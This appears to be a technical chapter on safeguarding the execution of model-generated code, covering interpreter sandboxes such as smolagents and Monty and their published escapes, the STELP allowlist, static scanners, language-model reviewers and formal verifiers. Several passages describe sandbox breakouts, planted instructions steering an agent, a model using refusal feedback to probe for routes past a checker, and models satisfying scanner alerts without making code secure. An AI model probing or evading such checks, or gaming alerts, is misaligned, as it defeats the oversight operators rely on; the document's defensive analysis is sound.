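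Researchers have since found several ways around it. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* records that in version 1.14.0, attackers could run arbitrary code on the host through permitted modules and functions, despite checks before and during execution; version 1.17.0 fixed this. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes another escape, through dunder attributes that the executor didn't fully check. An attacker could exploit it by planting instructions for the agent. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* includes a 2026 entry that reports the repair was incomplete and names the functions that handle calls, `with` statements, and combined assignments such as `+=`.

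These escapes all happen because the executor is a Python program that handles ordinary Python objects with all their attributes. It must block every unwanted attribute at each place where a program could reach one, and every construct it supports adds another place. The routes that defeat a denylist therefore still exist in the reimplemented interpreter.

Hugging Face has changed its advice accordingly. *Python code executors*, its current reference page, states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs users with untrusted code to a remote one, such as a container or a hosted virtual machine. GitLab lists a 2025 flaw in remote execution too, in how smolagents read data with pickle, a Python format for saving objects. Loading pickle data can run code. By default, smolagents now accepts only JSON, a plain data format, and raises an error for objects it can't safely convert.

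### Monty

Pydantic, a company best known for a Python library that validates data, makes a small interpreter called Monty specifically for generated code. It is written in Rust and doesn't contain the standard Python interpreter. Monty parses the program, compiles it to its own bytecode, and runs that on its own virtual machine. When the program needs something from outside, such as a file or a function the operator has supplied, Monty pauses and passes a description of the request to the surrounding application, called the host. The host controls the response, and then the program resumes.

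Pydantic's *Security Model* calls Monty a language-level sandbox, with no container or virtual machine. If the operator supplies no functions and no folders, a program can't read a file, open a network connection or start another process, because the interpreter has no operations for these. By default it can still read the clock and draw random numbers. Monty also blocks many of the ways a program could escape the sandbox through attributes. Pydantic's *Built-in functions* notes that built-in values have no `__class__` attribute, that a program can call their methods but can't store those methods or pass them around, and that an unlisted function name causes an error. When an operator gives the program an object from the host, the lists of attributes and methods the program may use on that object start out empty.

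Some features are missing from a language subset for reasons other than security. Pydantic's *Limitations* explains that Monty leaves out `socket`, `subprocess` and `ctypes`, among others, because they would breach the sandbox, while it lacks some other modules only because nobody has added them yet. An operator shouldn't base a policy on the absence of modules in the second group, since a later version may add them.

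Pydantic's list includes every feature program A uses, though Monty implements only part of most modules. The operator would provide a read-only folder containing just `sales.csv`, so `open` would find no other files. Program C's `eval` is also available, but the code in a cell would run under the same limits as the rest of the program.

Pydantic warns that functions supplied by the operator run with the host's full permissions, so a function that fetches any address it receives gives the program access to the whole network. Several safeguards also depend on settings. Local installations have no wall-clock deadline by default. Monty also reuses a worker process for up to 1,000 sessions, so a program that took over a worker might see later users' data. Pydantic recommends a new worker for each session when users don't trust one another.

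The interpreter is also part of the trusted base. In 2026 Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could break out of Monty and read a secret, and someone succeeded in less than 48 hours. *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) traces the break to two faults. Monty's garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, could free a list while the program was still sorting it. A section of code exempt from Rust's usual memory checks then let the attacker put other data in the list's place. A stricter allowlist would hardly have helped, because any reasonable policy would permit sorting a list.

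Pydantic patched the fault and re-examined the exempt code, and Hewitt expects no further memory errors. The event drew almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 addresses, so finding only one full escape is somewhat reassuring. But in August 2026 the core interpreter's release page on docs.rs, *monty 0.0.21*, described the project as experimental and "not ready for prime time". Pydantic's *Hack Monty*, the page for the contest's third round, confirms that the server under attack had no second sandbox behind the interpreter.

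Operators choose such interpreters partly for speed. Pydantic's *Monty* reports 1.2 milliseconds to obtain a sandbox and run ten commands, against 900 for Docker, a common container system, on the same machine. The comparison favours Monty because it uses workers that are already running and keeps its session between commands, while Docker starts from nothing and repeats all the earlier commands each time. The commercial version of Monty adds operating-system isolation, which an operator running hostile code should want anyway.

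### How STELP works

STELP, the Capital One checker by Shinde and colleagues, checks a program's syntax tree and then executes the program step by step inside Python. The operator writes a configuration that lists the permitted constructs, built-in functions, modules and outside tools, and STELP validates the parsed program against it. STELP then rewrites the program so that a dedicated function handles each type of node and applies the operator's controls. Calls to outside tools have time limits and automatic retries, and a separate service runs them in isolation.

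The Python version of STELP rewrites and executes code one statement at a time, and it refuses some lines only when execution reaches them. In one of the paper's examples, a plan uses a Wikipedia search tool and a database tool, then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the connection, but only after carrying out the earlier steps. If half-finished work is unacceptable, a pipeline should check every call in the tree before it executes anything.

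The safe programs in STELP's safety test are solutions to problems from HumanEval, a public test set. The model that inserted the weaknesses was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and people then removed the results that were wrong or irrelevant. Shinde and colleagues also ran all 634 programs, 470 of them unsafe, through CodeShield, Meta's scanner for insecure generated code:

| | STELP | CodeShield |
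|---|---|---|
| Unsafe programs blocked | 100% | 68% |
| Safe programs allowed | 98.1% | 93% |

CodeShield therefore missed about 150 unsafe programs and refused about 11 safe ones.

The speed test ran 262 programs 30 times each, both in STELP and in ordinary Python. STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds and a mean of 4.93 milliseconds. The mean is much higher because a few programs slowed down a lot. The worst delay was 520 milliseconds, more than twice the 200-millisecond time limit that STELP used in the safety test. Loops were among the slowest constructs, since STELP applies its controls to each step. The added time is negligible for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for outside tools, but it may matter for a program that loops over a large table.

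### What the perfect score is worth

Shinde and colleagues wrote the configuration for the safety test by finding the smallest set of permissions that let the safe programs run, and then adjusted it slightly. They tested it on those same programs, so the 98.1 per cent shows how well the configuration fits programs its designers had already examined. It would probably do worse on a new set of harmless programs. Program A would fail because the configuration does not permit `csv`, `open` or the `with` statement. It would be fairer to write the configuration from one half of the safe programs and test it on the other.

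The same choice makes the unsafe programs easier to block. Each is a safe program with something added, and the list permits little beyond what the safe programs need, so most additions use something that isn't on it. Of the 470 blocks, 311 were for a function that wasn't on the list and 22 were for an import. An allowlist should block these, but the results don't show how well it would work for tasks that need files or a network, which require a longer list.

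Some of the blocks are weak evidence about the policy. In 30 cases STELP stopped the program with an error such as a missing dictionary key, wrong type, numerical overflow or division by zero. Ordinary Python raises such errors too, so these programs might have failed harmlessly without STELP. Another 30 blocks came from limits on running time or the depth of nested calls. CodeShield examines programs without running them, so it could not score on either group. Shinde and colleagues also say that CodeShield isn't designed to detect ten of the twelve types of weakness in the test. The gap between 100 and 68 per cent is real for this set of programs, but it mostly reflects the difference between permitting a short list of functions and searching for known faults.

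STELP could still miss some unsafe programs despite its perfect score. Suppose it misses a fraction *p* of unsafe programs like those in the test. The chance of seeing no miss in 470 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^470, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0064. So at 95 per cent confidence, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent, or about one program in 157. The real uncertainty is greater, because the samples are variations on 164 solutions by a single model and so weren't fully independent.

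The bound also depends on future unsafe programs resembling the ones tested. The model that inserted the faults was given a description and examples of each weakness and told to add explanatory comments. It wasn't asked to get past STELP, and it received no feedback on which attempts came close. An attacker would look for permitted functions and attributes that give access to blocked operations, as the researchers who broke smolagents did. The STELP configuration permits attribute access and the `random` module, and its published lists cover constructs, functions and modules but not attributes. STELP blocks at least some dunder methods, and its other controls may stop such an attack, but a test without an attacker can't show whether they would.

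### Repairing refused programs

Blocking a program is more useful if the model that wrote it can correct it. When STELP blocks a program, it passes the error and the broken rule to a second model, which turns them into plain-language advice. The first model then rewrites the program. Using Llama 3.3 70B as the first model, Shinde and colleagues report that 90.2 per cent of samples were successfully repaired in under two retries. Another 8 per cent needed more than ten retries, which they attribute to the model's difficulty with the tasks.

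The repair rate may be lower in ordinary use. Each unsafe sample was a working program with a fault inserted, so a model could often repair it by removing the fault. A model whose whole approach depends on a forbidden module has to find another approach. Program C is an easy case, since replacing `eval` with `float` gives program A. But if some cells contain expressions such as `3*4`, the user will need a parser for simple arithmetic.

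Feedback also helps a model that is trying to get past the checker. Each explanation identifies the rule it broke, and each retry gives it another chance. If every attempt had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 6 per cent, and a model that learns from the explanations could do better. An operator should therefore limit the number of retries, record every refusal, and stop the task when a model keeps trying new routes to the same forbidden function.

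## Scanning for known weaknesses and dangerous data flows

An allowlist controls which operations a program may use, but not what data reaches them. The sales task needs so few operations that this hardly matters. But a program that manages a server may need a shell, and the danger then depends on what the program passes to it. Scanners look for such dangers without running the code.

Program D shows what they have to find:

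```python
import csv, os

def label(path):
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        row = next(csv.DictReader(f))
    width = int(row["width"])
    if width > 40:
        width = 40
    line = "-" * width
    command = "echo " + line + row["region"]
    os.system(command)

label("regions.csv")
```

Program D reads a width and a region's name from a file, then has the shell print a row of dashes followed by the name. Shells treat some punctuation as a break between commands, so a cell containing it could make the shell run a second command. Like program C, program D is dangerous on only a few files.

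### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes a shape in the syntax tree, such as a call to `os.system` whose argument isn't a fixed string. That rule matches the last line of `label` and raises an alert. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, works this way, as do most rules in Semgrep, which covers many languages. Invariant Labs' *Code Validation* shows how to run Semgrep on generated code just before it runs. One of its examples is a three-line program that reads a command from the user and passes it to the shell.

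A scanner's results depend on exactly how its rules are written. A rule that matches `os.system(input())` would miss that example, because the program first stores the input in a variable. A rule that flags every call to `os.system` would catch it, but would also flag a program that only runs `echo hello`.

Pattern rules need only the source file and usually run in well under a second. Their main weakness is that they match only code that is present. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, point out that a missing check often leaves nothing to match. For example, a web page that deletes a customer's record without checking who is asking may contain only ordinary calls.

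### Taint analysis

*Taint analysis* follows data through the program. Someone first lists the *sources*, where untrusted data enters, and the *sinks*, where it could do harm. In program D, the cells of the file are a source and `os.system` is a sink. The analyser then works through the function:

1. `row` comes from the file, so the analyser marks it as tainted.
2. `width` comes from `row`, but `int` either returns a whole number or fails. A whole number can't contain shell punctuation, so the analyser removes the mark.
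3. `line` depends only on `width` and a fixed dash, so it is clean.
4. `command` includes the region's name, so it is tainted.
5. `command` reaches `os.system`, and the analyser raises an alert.

If the program passed the name through `shlex.quote`, a Python function that makes text safe to include in a shell command, the pattern rule would still raise an alert, but a taint analyser that recognises the function would not. Taint analysis also catches program C if `eval` is on the list of sinks.

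Taint analysis misses any source or sink that nobody listed. It can also lose track of data that the program writes to a temporary file and reads back, or that passes through a library function it has no description of. Most taint analysers ignore what a program reveals through its conditions. For example, a program can compare each letter of a secret with a set of fixed letters and add the matching one to its output, which copies the secret without assigning it. Taint analysis can also raise false alarms. If program D accepted only names from a fixed list of regions, it would be safe, but the analyser might not recognise the check and might still report a problem.

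The computation a scan needs depends on how far the analyser follows the data. Semgrep's taint rules track data only within one file, according to *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026). CodeQL, a deeper analyser from GitHub, turns the program into a database, then queries it to find how control and data flow through the program.

### Abstract interpretation

Neither method checks the size of `width`. Without the limit of 40, a cell containing ten billion would make program D build a string far larger than a 256 MB memory limit allows. *Abstract interpretation* can rule this out. It runs the program on descriptions of values instead of actual values, and each description covers every value that could occur at that point. If the descriptions are ranges of numbers, the analysis of `width` goes like this:

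| Point in the program | Possible widths |
|---|---|
| After `int` | any whole number |
| Inside the `if`, before the assignment | 41 or more |
| Inside the `if`, after the assignment | exactly 40 |
| After the `if`, with both paths combined | 40 or less |

Python turns a negative width into an empty string, so `line` has between 0 and 40 characters whatever the file contains.

The result is a safe over-estimate that includes every value that can occur and may include some that never do. The extra values cause false alarms. If one path sets `x` to 1 and another sets it to 100, the combined range is 1 to 100, and the analyser will warn about dividing by `x - 50` even though `x` is never 50. The analysis also loses precision in loops. A counter's range could grow by one on every pass and the analysis would never finish, so after a few passes the analyser assumes the counter has no upper limit.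 It then tries to recover a limit from the loop's exit condition.

The analyser can establish that `command` begins with `echo`, but the region could be any string. Because the analyser can't rule out a second command, it raises an alert.

An analysis of this kind is sound only if it models the language and every library function correctly, and only for the property it checks. An analysis of number ranges won't reveal a missing password check, for example. When a sound analyser reaches a call to `eval`, it must assume the new code could do anything, unless it can limit what the passed string could contain. This kind of analysis can also be slow. Tang and colleagues found that two CodeQL queries that estimate number ranges could use up a 12-hour time limit on their own. Popular security scanners therefore rely mostly on patterns and taint rules and don't guarantee soundness.

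### CodeShield

Meta designed CodeShield, the scanner that missed about a third of the unsafe programs in STELP's test, to check generated code without much delay. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeShield's two tiers. The first uses lightweight patterns and takes about 60 milliseconds. If it finds something suspicious, the second runs a more thorough analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds. In Meta's own systems, about 90 per cent of inputs needed only the first tier.

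Every input goes through the first tier and a tenth go through the second, so the mean delay is about 60 + 0.1 × 300 = 90 milliseconds. This is small for an agent that already waits several seconds for a model. But the tenth of inputs that go through both tiers take around 360 milliseconds, and some take longer.

The second tier can't find anything that the first has missed, because it never receives that code. If the first tier flags a fraction *r*₁ of insecure programs and the second confirms a fraction *r*₂ of those, CodeShield's *recall*, the share of insecure programs that it flags, is *r*₁ × *r*₂. If the first tier flags 85 per cent, recall can't exceed 85 per cent, even with a perfect second tier. But the second tier can improve *precision*, the share of flagged programs that are insecure.

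Chennabasappa and colleagues report a precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 79 per cent for CodeShield. The same figures appear in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the detector inside CodeShield. Bhatt's team hand-labelled 50 model-written completions per language and compared the labels with the detector's output.

The detector's precision will be lower where insecure code is rarer. Suppose 30 per cent of the labelled completions were insecure, the average rate that Bhatt and colleagues measured across seven models. The detector's 96 per cent precision and 79 per cent recall would then imply that it flagged about 1.4 per cent of the secure completions. Models have improved since 2023, and Rahman and colleagues found that 6 per cent of working programs from Claude Opus 5 failed a security test, on a set of 80 tasks. At that rate,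 if the detector's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would be about 78 per cent.

### Tests that don't rely on a scanner

Semgrep and Bandit did far worse when Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, judged security independently of the scanners. Their study, from November 2026, used two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a much larger model. The models wrote Python for three benchmarks:

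- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, each with tests for function and for security.
- BaxBench has 84 web-server tasks. A server counts as insecure if at least one automated attack on it succeeds.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, chosen because Semgrep or Bandit had flagged a model's solution. Another language model decides whether each new program has a flaw that someone could exploit in that setting.

Lunghi and colleagues compared the scanners' alerts with these verdicts, counting only programs that worked. The results for DeepSeek were as follows, with the last column calculated from the others:

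| Benchmark | Programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall | Insecure among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 61.5% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 42.2% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 27.3% |

On SecEvalPlus, recall was between 4.2 and 5.6 per cent for all three models, so the scanners missed about 19 of every 20 insecure programs. On BaxBench they flagged about a third of DeepSeek's insecure servers, but flagged servers were slightly less likely to be insecure than servers in general, so the flags didn't help identify insecure ones. On RiskyPy the scanners caught nearly all the insecure programs, but only because they flagged nearly every program.

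The 75 per cent precision on SecEvalPlus comes from only 12 flagged programs, nine of them insecure. On BaxBench, a single rule that conflicts with the task produced the most alerts, so precision there is weak evidence of how the other rules perform. The RiskyPy verdicts are less certain, because two experienced engineers who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33. Errors in the verdicts would move precision towards the overall share of insecure programs and make the scanners look less informative than they are.

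An independent study also found low recall. Rahman and colleagues ran four scanners on working programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks with security tests. The scanners reported a relevant weakness in 15 per cent of the insecure programs and 12 per cent of the secure ones. Some of the tests enforce requirements that the tasks don't state. No scanner could be expected to detect violations of these, but they are unlikely to explain most of the misses.

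### Why the two sets of figures differ

The choice of tasks explains much of the difference in recall. Bhatt and colleagues ran their detector on open-source code and built their test prompts from the places it flagged. Some prompts gave a model the ten lines before the flagged code, and others asked it to write something similar, so the tests concentrated on weaknesses the detector already had rules for. RiskyPy selected its tasks in a similar way, and Semgrep and Bandit reached a recall of 80 to 94 per cent on them, as good as CodeShield's. SecEvalPlus starts from a list of common weaknesses, many of which have no recognisable pattern, and recall falls to about 5 per cent.

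The difference in precision comes more from what counted as insecure. Bhatt and colleagues were looking for insecure coding practices, not specific vulnerabilities. C's `strcpy` function copies text without checking that it fits, so using it is bad practice, but a program that uses it to copy one short fixed word may be impossible to attack. An alert on that program is correct if the goal is to find insecure practices, but a false positive if the goal is to find vulnerabilities. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* that the tests cover "obviously insecure coding practices" and not subtle bugs in a program's logic.

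The source of the labels also matters, because Meta's team labelled the completions by hand to assess its own detector, while Lunghi and colleagues relied on tests, attacks and a separate model. The scanners and their rules differed too, so the results don't show how CodeShield would do on SecEvalPlus. An operator who wants to know whether a program can be attacked should still give more weight to Lunghi's figures, because the tests and attacks check what the program does when it runs.

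### Sending alerts back to the model

Many pipelines send a scanner's alerts back to the model and prompt it to fix the code. Lunghi and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. In one, called Steering, Semgrep runs after each line the model writes. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the code from that line onwards, adds the alert and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue.

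The models followed this advice even when it was wrong. A BaxBench server runs in a container and must accept connections from outside it. This requires a network setting, called a binding, that Semgrep flags as risky. The prompt told the models to follow advice only if it didn't conflict with the task, yet they removed the required binding in 79 of 83 cases. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's servers that attacks could break into fell from 32.1 to 22.2 per cent, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9 to 48.0 per cent. Attacks can't succeed against an unreachable server, so a pipeline that counted only successful attacks would have recorded an improvement.

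Feedback also made the scanners' results less trustworthy. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues tried four kinds of scanner feedback with each of the three models. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were considered secure by the independent judge rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek, and fell in seven of the others. The scanner may have contributed little even to those two gains. Its feedback raised DeepSeek's share from 52.5 per cent to 64.4 and 66.2 per cent, but simply asking the model to criticise and revise its own code raised it to 63.5 per cent.

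The results depend on the rule and the model. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one is a small local change, and advice to do so helped more often than it hurt for two of the three models. Removing `eval` usually means restructuring the code around it. DeepSeek produced a working, secure program in 21 of the 33 cases where Semgrep flagged `eval`. The larger Qwen model did so in 2 of 63 cases and broke the program in 23. The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, so DeepSeek's results are probably a better guide to current models.

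An operator can reduce the damage by withholding alerts that conflict with the task and sending the model mainly those with a simple fix. After a repair, the pipeline needs a different check, such as a security test, because the model may have learned only how to avoid the alert.

### Semgrep on C and C++

Semgrep was just as poor at distinguishing vulnerable code from fixed code in C and C++. Tang and colleagues collected 20,000 versions of files from open-source projects, half from before a security fix and half from after one. Semgrep flagged 46.5 per cent of the vulnerable versions and 47.9 per cent of the fixed ones. Nearly two-thirds of its findings came from a single rule, which flags any use of `memset`, a common function for filling memory.

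Deeper analysis didn't help much. The newest version of CodeQL flagged 20.7 per cent of the vulnerable versions and 21.3 per cent of the fixed ones. Infer, which summarises what each function does and combines the summaries, did best in its 2024 release. That release flagged 10.2 per cent of the vulnerable versions and 5.1 per cent of the fixed ones, but the 2026 release lost that advantage.

This test is demanding because a fix may change only a few lines, and an alert about anything else in the file will appear both before and after it. Some alerts on fixed versions may also be about real flaws that nobody has repaired yet. The results therefore show only that the alerts rarely concern the flaw that the developers fixed, not that the alerts are worthless.

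The more troubling finding for a pipeline is that many scans were incomplete. In 79 per cent of the Semgrep cases, the output warned that the parser had failed on some code or that a rule had timed out, yet every run reported success. These files came from large projects, and short generated programs should cause fewer problems. A gate should still check for these warnings and reject any program that the scanner could only partly analyse.

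### Language models as reviewers

A language model can, in principle, detect a missing check because it doesn't need a pattern to match, but in practice its advantage over scanners can be small. Rahman and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the scanners on working programs from 148 tasks. With both at a false-alarm rate of 12 per cent, the model caught 21 per cent of the insecure programs and the scanners caught 18 per cent. The model cost $7.30 per thousand programs. Rahman and colleagues' own method caught 32 per cent. It measures how much less likely a model is to reproduce each piece of code when reviewing for security than when reviewing for style. Combining this method with the scanners raised the figure to 37 per cent, so each catches some programs the other misses.

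Models appear to do better in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026). Six models searched four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw, and found it in 35 to 63 per cent of attempts. These figures aren't comparable with Rahman's, because some of the prompts named the type of flaw to look for and Neef and colleagues checked only whether a report included the known one. The reports contained more than 1,600 findings, and the detection rates don't reflect how many of them were false. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are now several releases old, and newer ones may find more.

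Neef and colleagues ran each combination of model, prompt and plugin three times, and the answers varied between runs. The most consistent model gave the same result all three times in 95 per cent of combinations, while the two Qwen models did so in only half. Running a reviewer several times can therefore catch more flaws, but also raise more false alarms. It won't help with flaws that the models consistently overlook, such as one plugin's flaw that none of the six models ever found.

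Combining a model with a scanner can make the review worse. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to judge C and C++ functions with notes from an analyser attached. Some notes were true, some were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. True notes barely improved accuracy. False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms did much less harm, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

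Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the reviewer which notes were wrong, worked better. This recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and not statistically significant. The simplest precaution is to have the model review the code before it sees any scanner results suggesting the code is safe. Rahman and colleagues also delete comments before the review, so that claims in them about preventing attacks can't influence the result.

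### What a clean scan shows

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tested whether code that passes static scans can still be exploited. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples, and 654 produced no alerts. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, then looked for flaws in those 654 and tried to exploit them in isolated containers. It succeeded fully or partly with 95, or 14.5 per cent. The samples came from collections of deliberately risky code, so the rate for ordinary generated programs is probably lower, but a stronger model might have exploited more of the samples. Both scanners missed some of the most common flaws, including predictable random numbers and weak password hashing.

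A clean scan is more reassuring when the scanner has high recall for the flaws that matter. If 30 per cent of programs are insecure and CodeShield performs as it did in Meta's test, about 8 per cent of the programs it passes are insecure. For DeepSeek's programs on SecEvalPlus, a clean scan lowered the chance of a flaw only from 62.0 to 61.5 per cent.

A clean result from a pattern or taint scanner means only that none of its rules matched the code it could analyse. A clean result from a sound analysis is stronger evidence, but only about the property it checks. An alert about a forbidden call such as `eval` is a good reason to refuse a program, but passing a scan doesn't justify running it with more permissions.

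## Verifying a program against a proof or a strict format

A *verifier* accepts a program only if it can show that the program has a stated property, whereas a scanner accepts any program in which it finds no fault. Like an allowlist, a verifier can stop faults that nobody anticipated, but it also rejects some programs that do have the property, and someone has to state the property correctly. The receiver can keep the checking simple by accepting only code in a strict format or by asking whoever wrote the program to supply a proof.

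### WebAssembly validation

WebAssembly is a low-level code format for browsers and other hosts, and compilers can translate languages such as C and Rust into it. Its instructions take their inputs from a stack of values and put their results back on it. The host validates the code before running it. The method in WebAssembly's *Validation Algorithm* reads the code in a single pass and keeps a stack of the values' types instead of the values themselves.

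An example function has two inputs, a flag and a memory address, both 32-bit integers (`i32`). It returns 7 if the flag is non-zero, and otherwise returns the number stored at the address.

| Instruction | What the validator does | Types on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `block (result i32)` | records that the block must end with one `i32` | none |
| `i32.const 7` | adds an `i32` | `i32` |
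| `local.get 0` | adds the flag's type | `i32`, `i32` |
| `br_if 0` | removes the flag and checks that an `i32` is left for the end of the block | `i32` |
| `drop` | removes one type | none |
| `local.get 1` | adds the address's type | `i32` |
| `i32.load` | replaces the address with the loaded number | `i32` |
| `end` | checks that exactly one `i32` is left | `i32` |

If the flag is non-zero, `br_if 0` jumps to the end of the block. If the constant 7 had been a 64-bit number, the validator would have rejected the function at that instruction, because the jump would carry a value of the wrong type.

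A jump can only target a block or loop that encloses it, and the number after `br_if` identifies which one by counting outwards. The validator records these enclosing blocks on a second stack. A jump to a `block` goes to its end and a jump to a `loop` goes to its start, and the types must match those declared for that point. Every iteration of a loop therefore starts with the same types, so the validator needs only one pass over the code, however many times the loop runs.

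The validator can determine that the address is a 32-bit integer but not which one, so bounds are checked at run time. According to version 3.0 of the W3C standard (2026), a load outside the program's memory causes a *trap*, which stops the program immediately. The validation algorithm is sound and complete. Rice's theorem does not rule this out because validity depends on the code's form.

A valid program can still loop forever or corrupt data in its own memory. It can reach files or the network only through functions that the host supplies, so the host's choice of functions determines what other harm it can do. Validation reveals little about generated Python, because the module that the host validates is the Python interpreter, which is valid whatever program it runs. In that case, validation is useful as a layer of isolation.

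### Native Client

*Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes Google's earlier attempt to validate ordinary machine code in the browser. x86 instructions vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one makes the processor execute a different instruction, which a checker reading from the top would miss. Greg Morrisett, a co-author of the 2006 paper on enforcement, told The Register (2011) that checking every possible reading of the code was infeasible.

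Native Client avoided this by restricting the layout. No instruction could cross a 32-byte boundary, and jumps to computed addresses could land only on such boundaries. The validator could then decode every instruction that might run. The sandbox slowed programs by only about 5 per cent. Morrisett was particularly worried about the validator, however, and participants in a 2009 contest found bugs in the system. Google later dropped Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, whose format cannot express a jump into the middle of an instruction.

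### The eBPF verifier

Linux can load small programs in a bytecode called eBPF into its kernel, for example to filter network packets. A memory error in the kernel can compromise the whole machine, so a verifier examines each program first. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the verifier tracks the range of possible values in every register and stack slot.

This is abstract interpretation again, but the verifier follows each path separately instead of combining them. Suppose a program reads one byte from a packet and uses it as an index into a table with 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15. The byte can be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier rejects the program. If the programmer adds a test that exits when the index is above 15, the verifier checks two paths. The program stops on one, and on the other the index must be between 0 and 15, so the verifier allows the table read. The program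 needs no other bounds check at run time.

Following each path separately is precise but takes a lot of computation, since 20 independent branches produce more than a million paths. The verifier skips the rest of a path when an earlier, safe one already covers its current state. If it hasn't finished after examining a million instructions, it rejects the program, which may be harmless.

Mistakes in these calculations have been serious. In CVE-2020-8835, the verifier calculated the wrong ranges for some 32-bit operations. An attacker could construct an index that the verifier calculated to be inside a table when it was far outside. No run-time check remained to catch the difference, so the program could read and write kernel memory. CVE-2021-3490, a year later, was a similar error in the rules for bitwise operations.

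A verifier of this kind needs a correct range rule for every instruction and a correct method of skipping paths. The eBPF verifier's main source file had passed 20,000 lines by 2024, all of it in the trusted base. Major Linux distributions now stop ordinary users from loading eBPF programs by default, so they don't rely on the verifier alone against a hostile author. A pipeline that can tolerate the slowdown from run-time bounds checks should probably keep them, because they make an error in the verifier's arithmetic much less dangerous.

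### Proof-carrying code

The eBPF verifier is complicated partly because it has to determine why a program is safe without help from the program's producer. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) proposed giving that job to the producer. The receiver publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends a program with a proof that it follows the policy. The receiver then works out from the program and the policy what has to be true, and checks that the proof establishes it. The receiver doesn't need to trust the producer or consult anyone else.

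Here is a loop that adds up an array `a` with `n` entries, numbered from 0 to `n - 1`:

```python
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The policy is that every read of `a[i]` must stay in bounds, so 0 ≤ *i* < *n*. The producer supplies an *invariant*, a claim that holds at the start of every round. Here it is *i* ≥ 0. The receiver generates three conditions from the code:

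1. The invariant holds before the first round: 0 ≥ 0.
2. The read is in bounds: if *i* ≥ 0 and *i* < *n*, then 0 ≤ *i* < *n*.
3. The invariant still holds after a round: if *i* ≥ 0 and *i* < *n*, then *i* + 1 ≥ 0.

The first two conditions are immediate. The third is obvious for ordinary whole numbers, but in many languages adding 1 to a large integer can wrap round to a negative one. That can't happen here because *i* < *n*, so *i* + 1 is at most *n*, which the machine can already represent. The three conditions therefore cover arrays of every length.

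If the producer had written `<=` instead of `<`, the second condition would be "if *i* ≥ 0 and *i* ≤ *n*, then *i* < *n*". This is false when *i* equals *n*, so no proof exists and the receiver refuses the program. An attacker who alters the program after the proof is finished also alters the conditions, so either the proof no longer matches them or the altered program still follows the policy. Inventing a false invariant doesn't help the attacker, because it would fail the first or third condition.

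Checking an invariant is mechanical, even though finding a good one can take ingenuity. The receiver must generate the conditions itself, because a producer who chooses what to prove can prove something true but useless. The same procedure works on code that arrives while a program is running, if that code comes with a proof.

### Models that write proofs

Writing such proofs by hand took too much work for most software, but language models have greatly reduced that work. They mostly use Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, generate conditions from an annotated program and pass them to an automatic solver. Lean requires an explicit proof, which a comparatively small program called the *kernel* checks.

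*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on writing both a program and a proof from a formal specification. The models usually had five attempts per task.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

These rates are already out of date. VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, consists of competition problems in Rust with specifications and solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92 per cent of the problems on the first attempt. Given the specification and the code, it produced a valid Verus proof for only 14 per cent. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had translated all 1,007 problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every one (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026).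 The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

The two results come from different tests. Opus had up to 40 official checks per theorem and could read the errors after each, although 71 per cent of its proofs passed the first check. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus on the 50 problems from the original Verus task with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, so retries account for much of the improvement. The Verus proofs had been public since May, and Opus may have seen them in training. It can't have memorised Lean proofs of these theorems, because none existed.

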